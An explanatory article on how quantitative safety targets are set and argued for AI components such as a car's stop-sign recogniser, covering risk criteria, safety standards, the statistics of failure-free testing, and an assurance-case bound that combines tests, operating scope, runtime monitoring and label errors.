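# Quantitative safety targets for AI systems: what an assurance argument can justify that testing alone cannot

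## Quantitative safety targets and the arguments that support them

A quantitative safety target is the maximum allowed probability or rate of dangerous failure for a system or one of its components. Safety engineers have long set such targets for electronic equipment that protects people. They now also want them for AI components, whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules.

Suppose the developers of a car component that detects stop signs in camera images claim that it misses signs without warning in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. What would justify that claim?

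*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022), which uses this example, counts only safety-related failures that come without a warning. A safety-related failure is a wrong output that could lead to harm if nothing else in the system catches it. Reporting a sign that isn't there does not count. Neither does missing a sign if the component marks its output as doubtful, because the car can then slow down or hand over to the driver. The claim also has an operating scope, the conditions of use for which the developers designed and tested the component, which in this case is public streets in Germany.

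### Target and confidence

Kläs and colleagues ask for a failure probability below 0.002 at a confidence level of 0.9999. The confidence level describes the evidence for the recogniser's failure probability. In classical statistics, it is how often the method's bound would hold over repeated samples. If the developers repeatedly drew fresh test images and computed an upper bound each time, the bound would fall below the true failure probability at most once in 10,000 rounds on average. In Bayesian statistics, the confidence level is the probability that an assessor gives to the claim itself. Authors don't always keep the two meanings separate. Kläs and colleagues compute a classical interval and then describe its confidence level as the probability that the bound is true. This imprecision is common and mostly harmless until someone wants to combine the test results with earlier beliefs.

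The target needs a confidence level beside it because a recogniser that falls short of the target can still pass a test by chance. One that misses one sign in 100, five times the permitted rate, would get through 100 test images without a miss about 37% of the time. More testing can raise confidence without changing the recogniser. Retraining may improve the recogniser, but the old test results then no longer describe it.

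The developers answer the question with an assurance case, a structured argument that a claim about a system is true, together with its evidence and stated assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The main claim here is about missed signs. It rests on narrower claims that the test images represent German streets, that people labelled them correctly, and that the car will stay where it is meant to be. The evidence for these claims consists of test results, fleet records and expert judgements. An auditor should be able to trace the argument from the main claim to the evidence and find every assumption written out.

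### Where the number comes from

Kläs and colleagues chose 0.002 as an illustration. In a real project, the number starts from a risk acceptance criterion, a rule about how much risk people should tolerate.

Minimum endogenous mortality is the strictest of the principles commonly used to set safety targets. It requires that a technical system not add significantly to the death rates people already face, and the failure rates in existing safety standards derive from it. Those rates are so low that a function that depends on AI may be unable to achieve them. An alternative, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. This works for a new version of an old machine but gives little help with jobs no machine has done before, such as judging from a person's gestures whether that person is giving way.

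Positive risk balance fills the gap by changing the comparison. The new system must cause less harm than the human activity it replaces. BMW used this criterion for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, show how the criterion turns into a number, with accident figures that they chose for clarity and not for realism. Suppose that 10⁹ hours of manual driving produce 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. The human rate for severe or fatal injury is then

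(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

BMW requires the automated system to stay below that rate by a safety factor k greater than 1: k × λ(system) < λ(human), where λ is the injury rate. A factor of 2, for example, would lower the limit to 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The condition must hold separately for each level of injury, so a large drop in minor injuries cannot offset an extra death.

Some choices within this criterion change the target considerably. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause and the automated system cannot prevent. They also point out that a narrower operating scope can make the target harder to meet, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in those easier conditions. Because the balance is an average, a car could satisfy it while occasionally hitting something that no attentive human would hit. Accident statistics cannot show whether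 the public would accept that trade-off.

### From the vehicle to the component

A limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole car tells the team building the sign recogniser nothing until someone divides it up. BMW's engineers divide first by scenario. For a short-lived hazard, they compute the injury rate as

rate of the scenario × probability that the car behaves wrongly × probability of a collision × probability of injury.

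One of their scenarios is a stopped vehicle partly blocking a motorway lane. In the example, this happens once every 50 hours, a car that fails to react always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. If the budget for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human death rate in the same illustrative figures, the car may fail to react in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in two million. The engineers accept some other hazards even if the car doesn't react at all. For example, they estimate that a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would then cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. The team can move budget from one scenario to another once it learns how the real system performs.

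Engineers usually make the next division, from the car's behaviour to its parts, with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the dangerous event and traces back the combinations of failures that could produce it. If any one failure is enough to cause the event, the probabilities roughly add. If several failures must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car may run at most one stop sign in 100,000, and that a digital map catches all but one in 200 of the signs the camera component misses. The camera component may then miss up to 2 in 1,000. The map's figure has to hold for the signs the camera misses, and that is much harder to measure than the map's general record.

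Breaking a system's safety targets down into component requirements has had less attention than it deserves. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) centres its framework on this step, and presents this quantitative emphasis as a complement to the safety-case work that inspired it.

### Failure rates for hardware, levels for software

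IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a band of permitted failure. The band is a probability of failure each time they are needed for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and an hourly failure rate for functions that act often or continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
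|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column applies only to functions that face a demand no more than about once a year. A car meets stop signs far more often, so a miss probability of 0.002 does not put the stop-sign recogniser at level 2. At one sign an hour, that probability gives 2 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, 200 times the loosest hourly figure in the table. Unless the rest of the car catches nearly all of those misses, the target is much too weak.

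In practice engineers have used these numbers for hardware. Parts wear out and break at random, databases record how often, and an analyst can add up the rates. Software doesn't wear out. It produces the same output given the same input in the same state, so its faults are systematic, meaning they are there from the start and appear whenever the triggering input arrives. Werling and colleagues note that there are no broadly accepted statistical methods for validating software reliability. The required failure rate for software therefore sets a level, which determines how rigorous the development process must be. The draft software part of the next edition, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, keeps this approach and grades techniques by the "systematic capability" that the software needs. A developer who follows the process for level 3 has done what experts consider appropriate for software with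 a required failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but has not shown that the software achieves that rate.

A trained network is deterministic in the same sense as other software. Kläs and colleagues nevertheless think it should be given a failure probability, because systematic faults very probably remain after training and good techniques exist for estimating how often they will become active. The randomness comes from which image reaches the camera next. Strictly, the same reasoning would allow a failure probability for ordinary software, but more faults remain in a trained network after the developers have done their best. The BMW paper gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of no more than one metre. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always find violations, so a process that required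 correcting every error found would never finish.

BMW's solution is to use statistics for performance shortfalls and prescribed processes for programming faults, which the final risk estimate leaves out. So even a fully worked-out risk estimate for a vehicle may depend on an unquantified assumption that the code has few enough bugs. The definition of the stop-sign failure does not separate performance shortfalls from programming faults.

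### The standards in late 2026

The second edition of IEC 61508, IEC (2010), is still in force. Voting on the general part of the third, IEC (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* sorts AI software into three technology classes and applies as it stands only to the first. For the second, developers need additional requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft still allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs any of the three classes.

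Road vehicles have their own standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which are departures from the car's specified behaviour, and grades them from A to D by exposure, severity and how easily people could control the situation. A car that fails to slow down for potholes is not malfunctioning if nobody specified that it should. The software part in force is ISO (2018), which ISO confirmed in 2024. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of the next edition.

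ISO 21448, whose current version is ISO (2022), covers harm caused by a car when nothing has broken but the specification was inadequate or the sensors and algorithms were not good enough. ISO began studying a working draft of its successor in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) published and has since marked for revision, extends both to machine learning. In October 2026, ISO registered a project for a full standard on general AI safety requirements.

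These documents give little guidance on deriving a component-level target from a vehicle-level one. Werling and colleagues criticize ISO 21448 for recommending this breakdown for highly automated cars without explaining clearly how to do it, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done.

### Why a fixed target is not the only test

Some targets are easy to meet. For example, a high failure probability might be acceptable for a new warning about a small hazard that people have always tolerated, because even a warning that often fails is better than none. A developer who met that target could stop there and leave cheap improvements unmade. The principle "as low as reasonably practicable" prohibits this by requiring developers to keep reducing risk as long as further measures bring a worthwhile gain at a reasonable cost. What is reasonable changes as the technology improves.

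This principle is also insufficient on its own, because a car can satisfy it without being safe enough to sell. A recogniser that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong may be the best that anyone can reasonably build, but its error rate would still be 2.5 times the 0.002 target.

In 2021, Kläs and colleagues proposed an assurance case that splits near the top into two branches. One argues that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the other that the component meets a fixed target at a stated confidence. Specification and operation contribute to both branches, testing on unseen data only to the second, and building and analysing the model only to the first. For example, a team might search for better training settings until the gains level off. That is a good reason to believe the team made a proper effort, but it doesn't measure the faults that remain.

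The researchers conceded that critics could attack either side. Nobody has mature knowledge of which development measures work and how well, and little field experience supports the targets. They hoped that operational data would help with both problems. The strict division is also open to dispute, because an assessor who knows how carefully a team worked may reasonably have some confidence in the component before the first test, and the second branch does not account for that confidence.

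The second branch also raises the question of whether the case is honest, or at least complete. The integrity of an assurance case is how far people can rely on its conclusion because the case includes the relevant factors and doubts, and would fail if the system were unsafe. (This is unrelated to safety integrity levels.) Suppose the developers of the recogniser report a good test result but do not mention cars that cross into France or test images with the wrong label. Even if their arithmetic is correct, the case could have the same conclusion for a recogniser that fails to meet its target in daily use.

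Kläs and colleagues see two problems with using tests alone to argue that a system meets its target. Developers get no credit for mechanisms that catch errors during operation, so a useful system may never reach the road. They may also overestimate safety, because the calculation leaves out use outside the operating scope and flaws in the data, such as wrong labels. Giving credit for a runtime monitor, which checks during operation for likely failures or use outside the scope, makes the target easier to reach, while accounting for out-of-scope use and flawed data makes it harder.

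## The view that testing sets the limit on what can be claimed

A cautious assessor could give no credit for monitors, good design or careful development, and claim no more than tests have shown. Such credit depends on someone's estimate of how much safer these measures make the system, and people who overlooked a fault in the system may also overlook it when they make the estimate. Statistical testing, which uses a random sample that represents real use, needs no such estimate. Even if the developers of the stop-sign recogniser never thought about signs half covered by snow, those signs will turn up in a representative sample about as often as they do on the road, and any that the recogniser misses will be counted as failures.

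In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (2021), a talk on autonomous vehicles, Strigini calls operating a system and counting its failures the black-box approach. The clear-box alternative calculates the risk from detailed knowledge of the design. Strigini considers the clear-box approach useful for guiding designers but less trustworthy for predicting the risk of a complex system, because it requires accurate knowledge of too many things. The drawback of the black-box approach is that counting failures takes a long time.

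### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure probability below p at confidence 1 − α, testers need so many trials that a system with failure probability p would pass by luck at most a fraction α of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

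The last step works because −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so testers need roughly 3/p trials without a failure. If p is instead a failure rate per hour, they need roughly 3/p hours without a failure.

Showing that the stop-sign recogniser meets its target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence takes ln(10,000)/0.002, or about 4,600, images without a miss, which is feasible. Some driver-assistance targets are also feasible to test. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. Under the rule, testing that target takes 3,000 hours without a failure.

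Safety is harder to show by testing for a whole car without an attentive driver. If human drivers average 3.85 million km between collisions, a car must drive about 11.6 million km without one to show at 95% confidence that it does at least as well. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h around the clock could cover that in about three months. Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so the distance needed is much longer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculates that 275 million miles without a death would be needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Driverless fleets have since covered distances of this order, but in commercial service rather than before release. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule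 requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

Shorter tests provide very little evidence about such targets. A car that kills one person per 10 million miles has a 90% chance of getting through its first million without a death, while a car ten times safer has a 99% chance. A million miles without a death therefore hardly helps to tell them apart.

Car makers already use the rule. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace it to an annex of ISO 21448, where it sets the test distance for an automatic emergency braking system that might activate for no reason. The standard prescribes no confidence level, and its example uses 67%. At that level the multiplier is 1.1 instead of 3, and at 99% it is 4.6. The easiest way to shorten a test is therefore to require a lower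 confidence level, which Betschinske and colleagues warn could look like negligence.

### What a failure costs

Even a good system often fails a test that allows no failures. At 95% confidence, a system with half the permitted failure rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. Testers can plan for this by allowing some number of failures k. If λ is the number of failures they would expect from a system exactly at the limit, they need a test long enough that

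e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!) ≤ α.

| Failures allowed | Multiplier at 95% confidence | Miles needed for the American death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

One failure thus raises the requirement by 58% if the testers allowed for it beforehand. Suppose instead that they planned for none but, after seeing one, extended the test to 4.74 and would pass the system if it had no further failure. A system exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extensions. In practice, a serious failure also leads to a repair, and testing of the repaired system has to start again from zero.

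A sequential test, which lets testers check the running total and stop whenever the evidence is clear, avoids the restarts. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, such a test can require less testing than the zero-failure minimum only if the testers accept a chance of more than 92% of rejecting a system that is as good as they hoped.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement at 95% confidence. Their fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far. A car with a death rate only 5% lower would need 215 billion miles.

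*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. It has little effect on the 11 billion, because the assumed car would kill about 99 people over that distance. It does matter for much safer cars. For a car with an 80% lower death rate, the approximate formula gives 177 million miles, less than the minimum for a car that kills nobody. An exact calculation gives about 580 million, so the approximation understates the distance required in this case.

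### Even odds

Aircraft engineers faced the problem decades before car makers did. A common target in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which is reasonable given the size of fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such critical system each would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

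In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long black-box testing would take. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Testing can be much faster for systems that act rarely and can be exercised quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so running the tests faster than real use would save little time.

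Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking a Bayesian question: after t₀ hours without a failure, how long will the system keep working? They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ. They also needed a prior distribution, which describes what the assessor believes about λ before the test. To represent ignorance, they gave every rate from zero upwards the same weight. Strictly this is not a probability distribution, because the weights add up to infinity, but after t₀ failure-free hours it yields a proper one with density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that distribution gives

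P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without failure. It has a 95% chance of running just another 53 hours without failure.

With the same prior, the assessor is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, the same bound that the classical zero-failure rule gives. This bound is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system with a failure rate of 3/t₀ would fail three times, on average, in the next t₀ hours.

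Littlewood and Strigini themselves called this prior rather unrealistic, since most assessors know something about the system. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor's prior confidence, the probability given to a claim before seeing the test results, had to be 45.8%. The test added the other 4.2 percentage points. A different prior can therefore support a stronger conclusion, but someone has to justify that prior.

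### Why other evidence falls short

Developers usually have more evidence than a record of failure-free operation, such as a history of faults found and fixed, which statistical models called reliability growth models can extrapolate. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Improvement slows because frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault, but most growth models assume that it doesn't.

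Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs whose failure probability had dropped steeply as the programmers removed faults. They assumed that this trend would continue all the way to the target, which favored the models. For one program, the trend implied that 23 faults had to be removed before it was good enough for a ten-hour flight. Waiting for the last of them to appear would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

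Redundancy could support a stronger claim if the versions of a program fail independently, because their small failure probabilities can then be multiplied. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each of which fails once in a million executions, and the system fails only if at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, the system fails in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of executions, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the hourly figure lies between zero and about 10⁻².

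Knowing that a system combines several versions of a program does not remove the need for long tests. The system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together, so the rate of joint failures must be below the target. Measuring a rate that low takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and two fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A team that inferred from this that the versions fail independently would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, several hundred times too low. A more elaborate model of joint failures would need even more testing, to show that it holds for many systems. Experiments with separately written programs had already found joint failures. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect them, which is that an input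 that makes one team's program fail is probably hard for the other teams' programs too.

Good development practice leaves a similar gap. If a method has produced n systems and all of them met the target, an assessor who knows nothing else about the method should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After five successes, the assessor should still allow a one in seven chance that the next system will miss the target. Even this is generous, because hardly anyone has shown that earlier systems met such targets. Mathematical proofs can rule out some faults entirely, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate.

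Littlewood and Strigini think developers should combine all this evidence, and that a good record followed by a long test justifies more confidence than either alone, but still not enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method's record makes an assessor 90% sure that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and that otherwise its rate is 10⁻⁵. A test of 10,000 hours without failure raises the 90% to only 90.9%, because a system with the higher rate would also have about a 90% chance of passing. If the alternative rate were 10⁻³, the same test would practically rule it out. Feasible tests can catch systems that are far off the target, but they do little to resolve the doubt that matters here, which is about systems that are moderately off.

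Some of these systems may well meet their targets, but by this argument nobody would know until they had been in use for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini preferred designs that rely less on software, as in the British nuclear industry, under whose guidelines assessors should never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. They criticised aviation for requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, certifying software on the basis of good practice.

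In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that even sympathetic writers took their 10⁻⁴ example to mean a fixed limit, of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, on what can be claimed. They had proposed no fixed limit, and they consider it absurd to apply one to everything from a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system to air traffic control. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the state of knowledge. They still consider their basic message valid and note that requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a proposed newer design needed 10⁻⁹.

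Over those twenty years, cheap, fast computers had made it feasible to run very long tests on simulated hardware. But other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that marks the answers recognises every wrong one. If there is a 5% chance that the marking program cannot recognise the failures that matter, no number of further runs will remove that doubt.

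### Scenarios and simulation

In BMW's example, a car encounters a stopped vehicle only once every 50 hours and must fail to react no more than once in two million encounters. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes six million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of ordinary driving. Scenario-based testing reduces the time by staging the encounters on a test track or in a simulator, but six million are still needed, which is far too many for a track.

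Testers also have to decide which scenarios to run and when to stop. Many stop when they have covered enough combinations of conditions such as speed, weather and road layout. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that coverage depends on how finely the testers divide these conditions, which is partly arbitrary. Coverage also doesn't measure the remaining risk, so a team could cover every combination on its list and still not know how often the car will crash.

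To estimate that risk, the team needs two numbers for each class of scenario: how often the class occurs on the road, wᵢ, and how often the car fails in it, θᵢ. The overall probability of failure per scenario is then

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

The formula lets testers concentrate on rare, dangerous situations without exaggerating their share of the risk, but they still need evidence that the ordinary ones are safe. If ordinary driving makes up 99.9% of scenarios and the target is one failure per million, they need about three million ordinary scenarios without a failure, or some other reason to believe that ordinary driving is safe.

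Scenario-based testing may not even be the better way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random driving for a car with a single fault, which the developers repair if they see it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fault affects 1% of the scenarios in one class, and that the team can run 10,000 tests. It can spread the tests evenly over 100 classes or sample scenarios as they occur on the road. If the faulty class makes up one in 10,000 real scenarios, the even spread finds the fault 63% of the time and random sampling only 1%. If the class makes up one in ten, the even spread still finds the fault 63% of the time, but random sampling almost never misses it. In that case, the even spread leaves an average failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per scenario, roughly 8,000 times that left by random sampling. Which method makes the car safer therefore depends on where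 the faults are, which the team doesn't know beforehand.

Because simulators can run millions of scenarios, the main difficulty becomes showing that the simulated car fails as often as the real one, rather than running enough tests. Zhao and colleagues propose requiring that the estimates from simulation and from the road differ by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen confidence. In their example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss, or 3.4%, against 45 of 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. With a tolerance of two percentage points and a required confidence of 95%, the simulator fails the check because the confidence is only 83%. Running another 2,000 simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The team then improves the simulator, gets 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and just passes. A further 50,000 runs put the simulated rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

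That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The check against the road allowed an error of two percentage points, more than half the rate the team was trying to measure. That error may be acceptable for near misses. But if the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly show no failures, and a simulator that wrongly showed none would match those results perfectly. Checking on the road that the rate really is that low would take about 300 million scenarios, so the zero-failure rule still applies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that a simulator can have the right failure rate while producing the wrong failures. Trust in it must come partly from the quality of its physical models and of its development, and they leave the method for combining that evidence with test results to future work.

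Regulators accept simulation as part of a wider case. The European Union requires manufacturers of automated driving systems to supplement tests with documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and its rules include criteria for assessing simulation results.

Developers can sometimes reuse road data to test later versions of a system. They commonly replay recorded drives through new software, which avoids a new road test if only the software has changed and they have validated the replay. But a new sensor, or an old one in a different position, may record the same road differently. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other ways to reduce test driving and found none that could fully replace it.

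One of the more promising methods uses near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Analysts measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a distribution to the most extreme cases, and extrapolate to collisions. In studies of ordinary driving, the results agreed with accident statistics and required far less distance than a zero-failure test, but they changed considerably with the measure of closeness that the analysts chose. The extrapolation also works only if crashes continue the pattern of the near misses, which may not be true when a car fails to detect an obstacle, because such failures may cause crashes without producing near misses.

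## The view that tests, monitoring, scope and data quality belong in one calculation

An assessor who counts only test failures still makes assumptions about scope, data quality and monitoring. The miss rate on images of German streets matches the miss rate in use only if the car stays on German streets, and wrong labels can hide misses from the count. An assessor who leaves both factors out of the calculation assumes that the car never leaves German streets and that no misses are hidden, which is the most favourable case. Leaving out the runtime monitor is the least favourable choice, because it amounts to assuming that the monitor catches no misses.

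Kläs and colleagues prefer to estimate each factor, because they think relying on tests alone can both block a justified claim and overstate safety. Most of the earlier AI assurance cases they reviewed took their numerical estimates from test results and described the other factors in words. Some proposals asked developers to document the flaws in their data, but none explained how much a documented flaw should change the estimated failure probability.

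### Building the bound

The calculation puts an upper limit on the probability that the recogniser misses a stop sign without a warning. The developers first test the recogniser on 100,000 images of stop signs, a representative sample from German streets. They need no images without stop signs, because only missed signs count. They use the number of misses to compute f, an upper bound on the miss probability within the operating scope, at a confidence level of 0.9999. f meets the target of 0.002 only if there are fewer than 149 misses. A recogniser with a miss probability of exactly 0.002 would miss about 200 signs on average, so the limit is set about a quarter below that to make passing by luck unlikely.

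If the car never left its scope, the calculation could stop there. But some cars will cross into France, and others will meet a redesigned sign or streets that have changed since the developers collected their images. Let s be the probability that a use falls outside the scope. Then

P(miss) = P(miss | in scope) × (1 − s) + P(miss | out of scope) × s.

The developers have a bound for the first conditional probability but not for the second, because there are endless ways to be outside the scope and no representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst and count every out-of-scope use as a failure:

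P(miss) ≤ f(1 − s) + s.

They estimate s from fleet data on where cars have been, recorded images, how often signs have changed in the past, and expert judgement. Because s rises over time, the safety claim holds only until some date. In the example, s is 0.0005, or one use in 2,000, which lowers the permitted f from 0.002 to (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.

The worst-case assumption that the recogniser fails on every use outside the scope is harsh, because French stop signs carry the same word as German ones and it would probably read most of them. Under this assumption, one out-of-scope use in 2,000 takes up a quarter of the target, and if s were above 0.002, no test result could bring the system within the target. Developers who find this too strict can add France to the scope and test there, which replaces the assumed certain failure with a measured failure rate.

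The next term gives credit for the runtime monitor. Let d be a lower bound on the share of in-scope misses that the monitor marks as doubtful. In the example the recogniser misses about 200 of the 100,000 signs and the monitor marks 85 of those misses. That is 42.5%, but with only 200 cases the lower bound at 0.9999 confidence is 0.30. Subtracting the detected misses gives

P(unwarned miss) ≤ f(1 − s − d) + s,

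and the permitted f rises to 0.0021.

The car can also detect when it has left its scope. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of all out-of-scope uses happen abroad and that a GPS check detects 99% of those. The share of out-of-scope uses detected, g, is then 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. This reduces the last term from s to s(1 − g) and raises the permitted f again, to 0.0025.

Finally, some labels are wrong. If someone has labelled a stop sign as something else and the recogniser makes the same mistake, the test counts the answer as correct. Images that confuse people probably confuse the recogniser too, so Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss, rather than that the recogniser does equally well on correctly and wrongly labelled images. The miss probability within the scope is then at most f + ℓ, where ℓ is the probability of a wrong label. Developers can estimate ℓ by having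 several people label the same images and measuring how often they disagree. The example uses 0.001. In a calculation with only tests and labels, this lowers the limit on misses in the test from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

With all the terms in place, the bound is

P(unwarned miss) ≤ (f + ℓ)(1 − s − d) + s(1 − g).

### One recogniser, five answers

Kläs and colleagues give the permitted test result at each stage but do not follow one recogniser through all of them. The last column below follows a recogniser that misses 148 signs, the most the tests-only rule allows, through every stage. This new calculation uses their formulas and inputs, with f rounded up to 0.0020.

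| Factors counted so far | Permitted f | Bound for a recogniser with 148 misses | Meets 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.0020 | 0.00200 | Just |
| + use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.00250 | No |
| + detected misses | 0.0021 | 0.00190 | Yes |
| + detected out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 0.00165 | Yes |
| + wrong labels | 0.0015 | 0.00235 | No |

The verdict changes three times although the recogniser stays the same. The second and third rows support the complaint about blocked claims, because once the assessor counts out-of-scope use, the recogniser meets the target only with the monitor. The last row supports the complaint about overstated safety, because the recogniser passed on tests alone but its final bound is 18% above the target. The recogniser may still be safe, since its true failure probability may be well below the bound, but the developers have not shown that it is below 0.002.

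In this example, the full calculation permits about 105 misses even with credit for monitors, compared with 148 on tests alone. A consistently cautious assessor, who counted out-of-scope use and wrong labels but gave no credit for detection, would permit only about 25, far fewer than the tests-only rule that people usually call cautious.

All the inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. The recogniser would pass if the label-fault rate were just below 0.0005 (one label in 2,000) instead of 0.001 (one in 1,000), and it is far from obvious that anyone can measure that difference reliably. The order of the rows does not affect the last one, but a team that stopped after the fourth would have a pass and an argument that looked complete, which matters for how far people can trust such a case.

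### Checking the formula

The formula contains a small error. The monitor can only catch in-scope misses when the car is in scope, so the detection term should carry the factor (1 − s) too. The exact version is

P(unwarned miss) ≤ (f + ℓ)(1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − g).

The published version subtracts too much, by (f + ℓ) × s × d. That makes the system look slightly safer than it is, but with these figures the difference is less than one in two million, negligible beside a target of 0.002. The exact version is also easier to use, because with the factor restored a higher miss rate can't lower the bound. Kläs and colleagues have to assume that d is no greater than 1 − s to rule that out.

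More importantly, the formula assumes that the monitor also catches 30% of the misses that wrong labels hide, because it multiplies ℓ by the same factor as f. But the developers measured the monitor on misses that the labels revealed. The hidden ones come from images that people misread, and a monitor may do worse on those. If we assume that it catches none of them, the bound for the recogniser with 148 misses rises from 0.00235 to 0.00265, and the permitted f falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011.

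The test set contains only images labelled as stop signs, so it leaves out any stop sign with the wrong label. For the bound to hold, the label term ℓ must be the share of real stop signs that have the wrong label, and the developers have to look for them among the images they set aside. The opposite mistake, labelling a different sign as a stop sign, errs on the safe side, because the test counts a miss when the recogniser correctly reports no stop sign.

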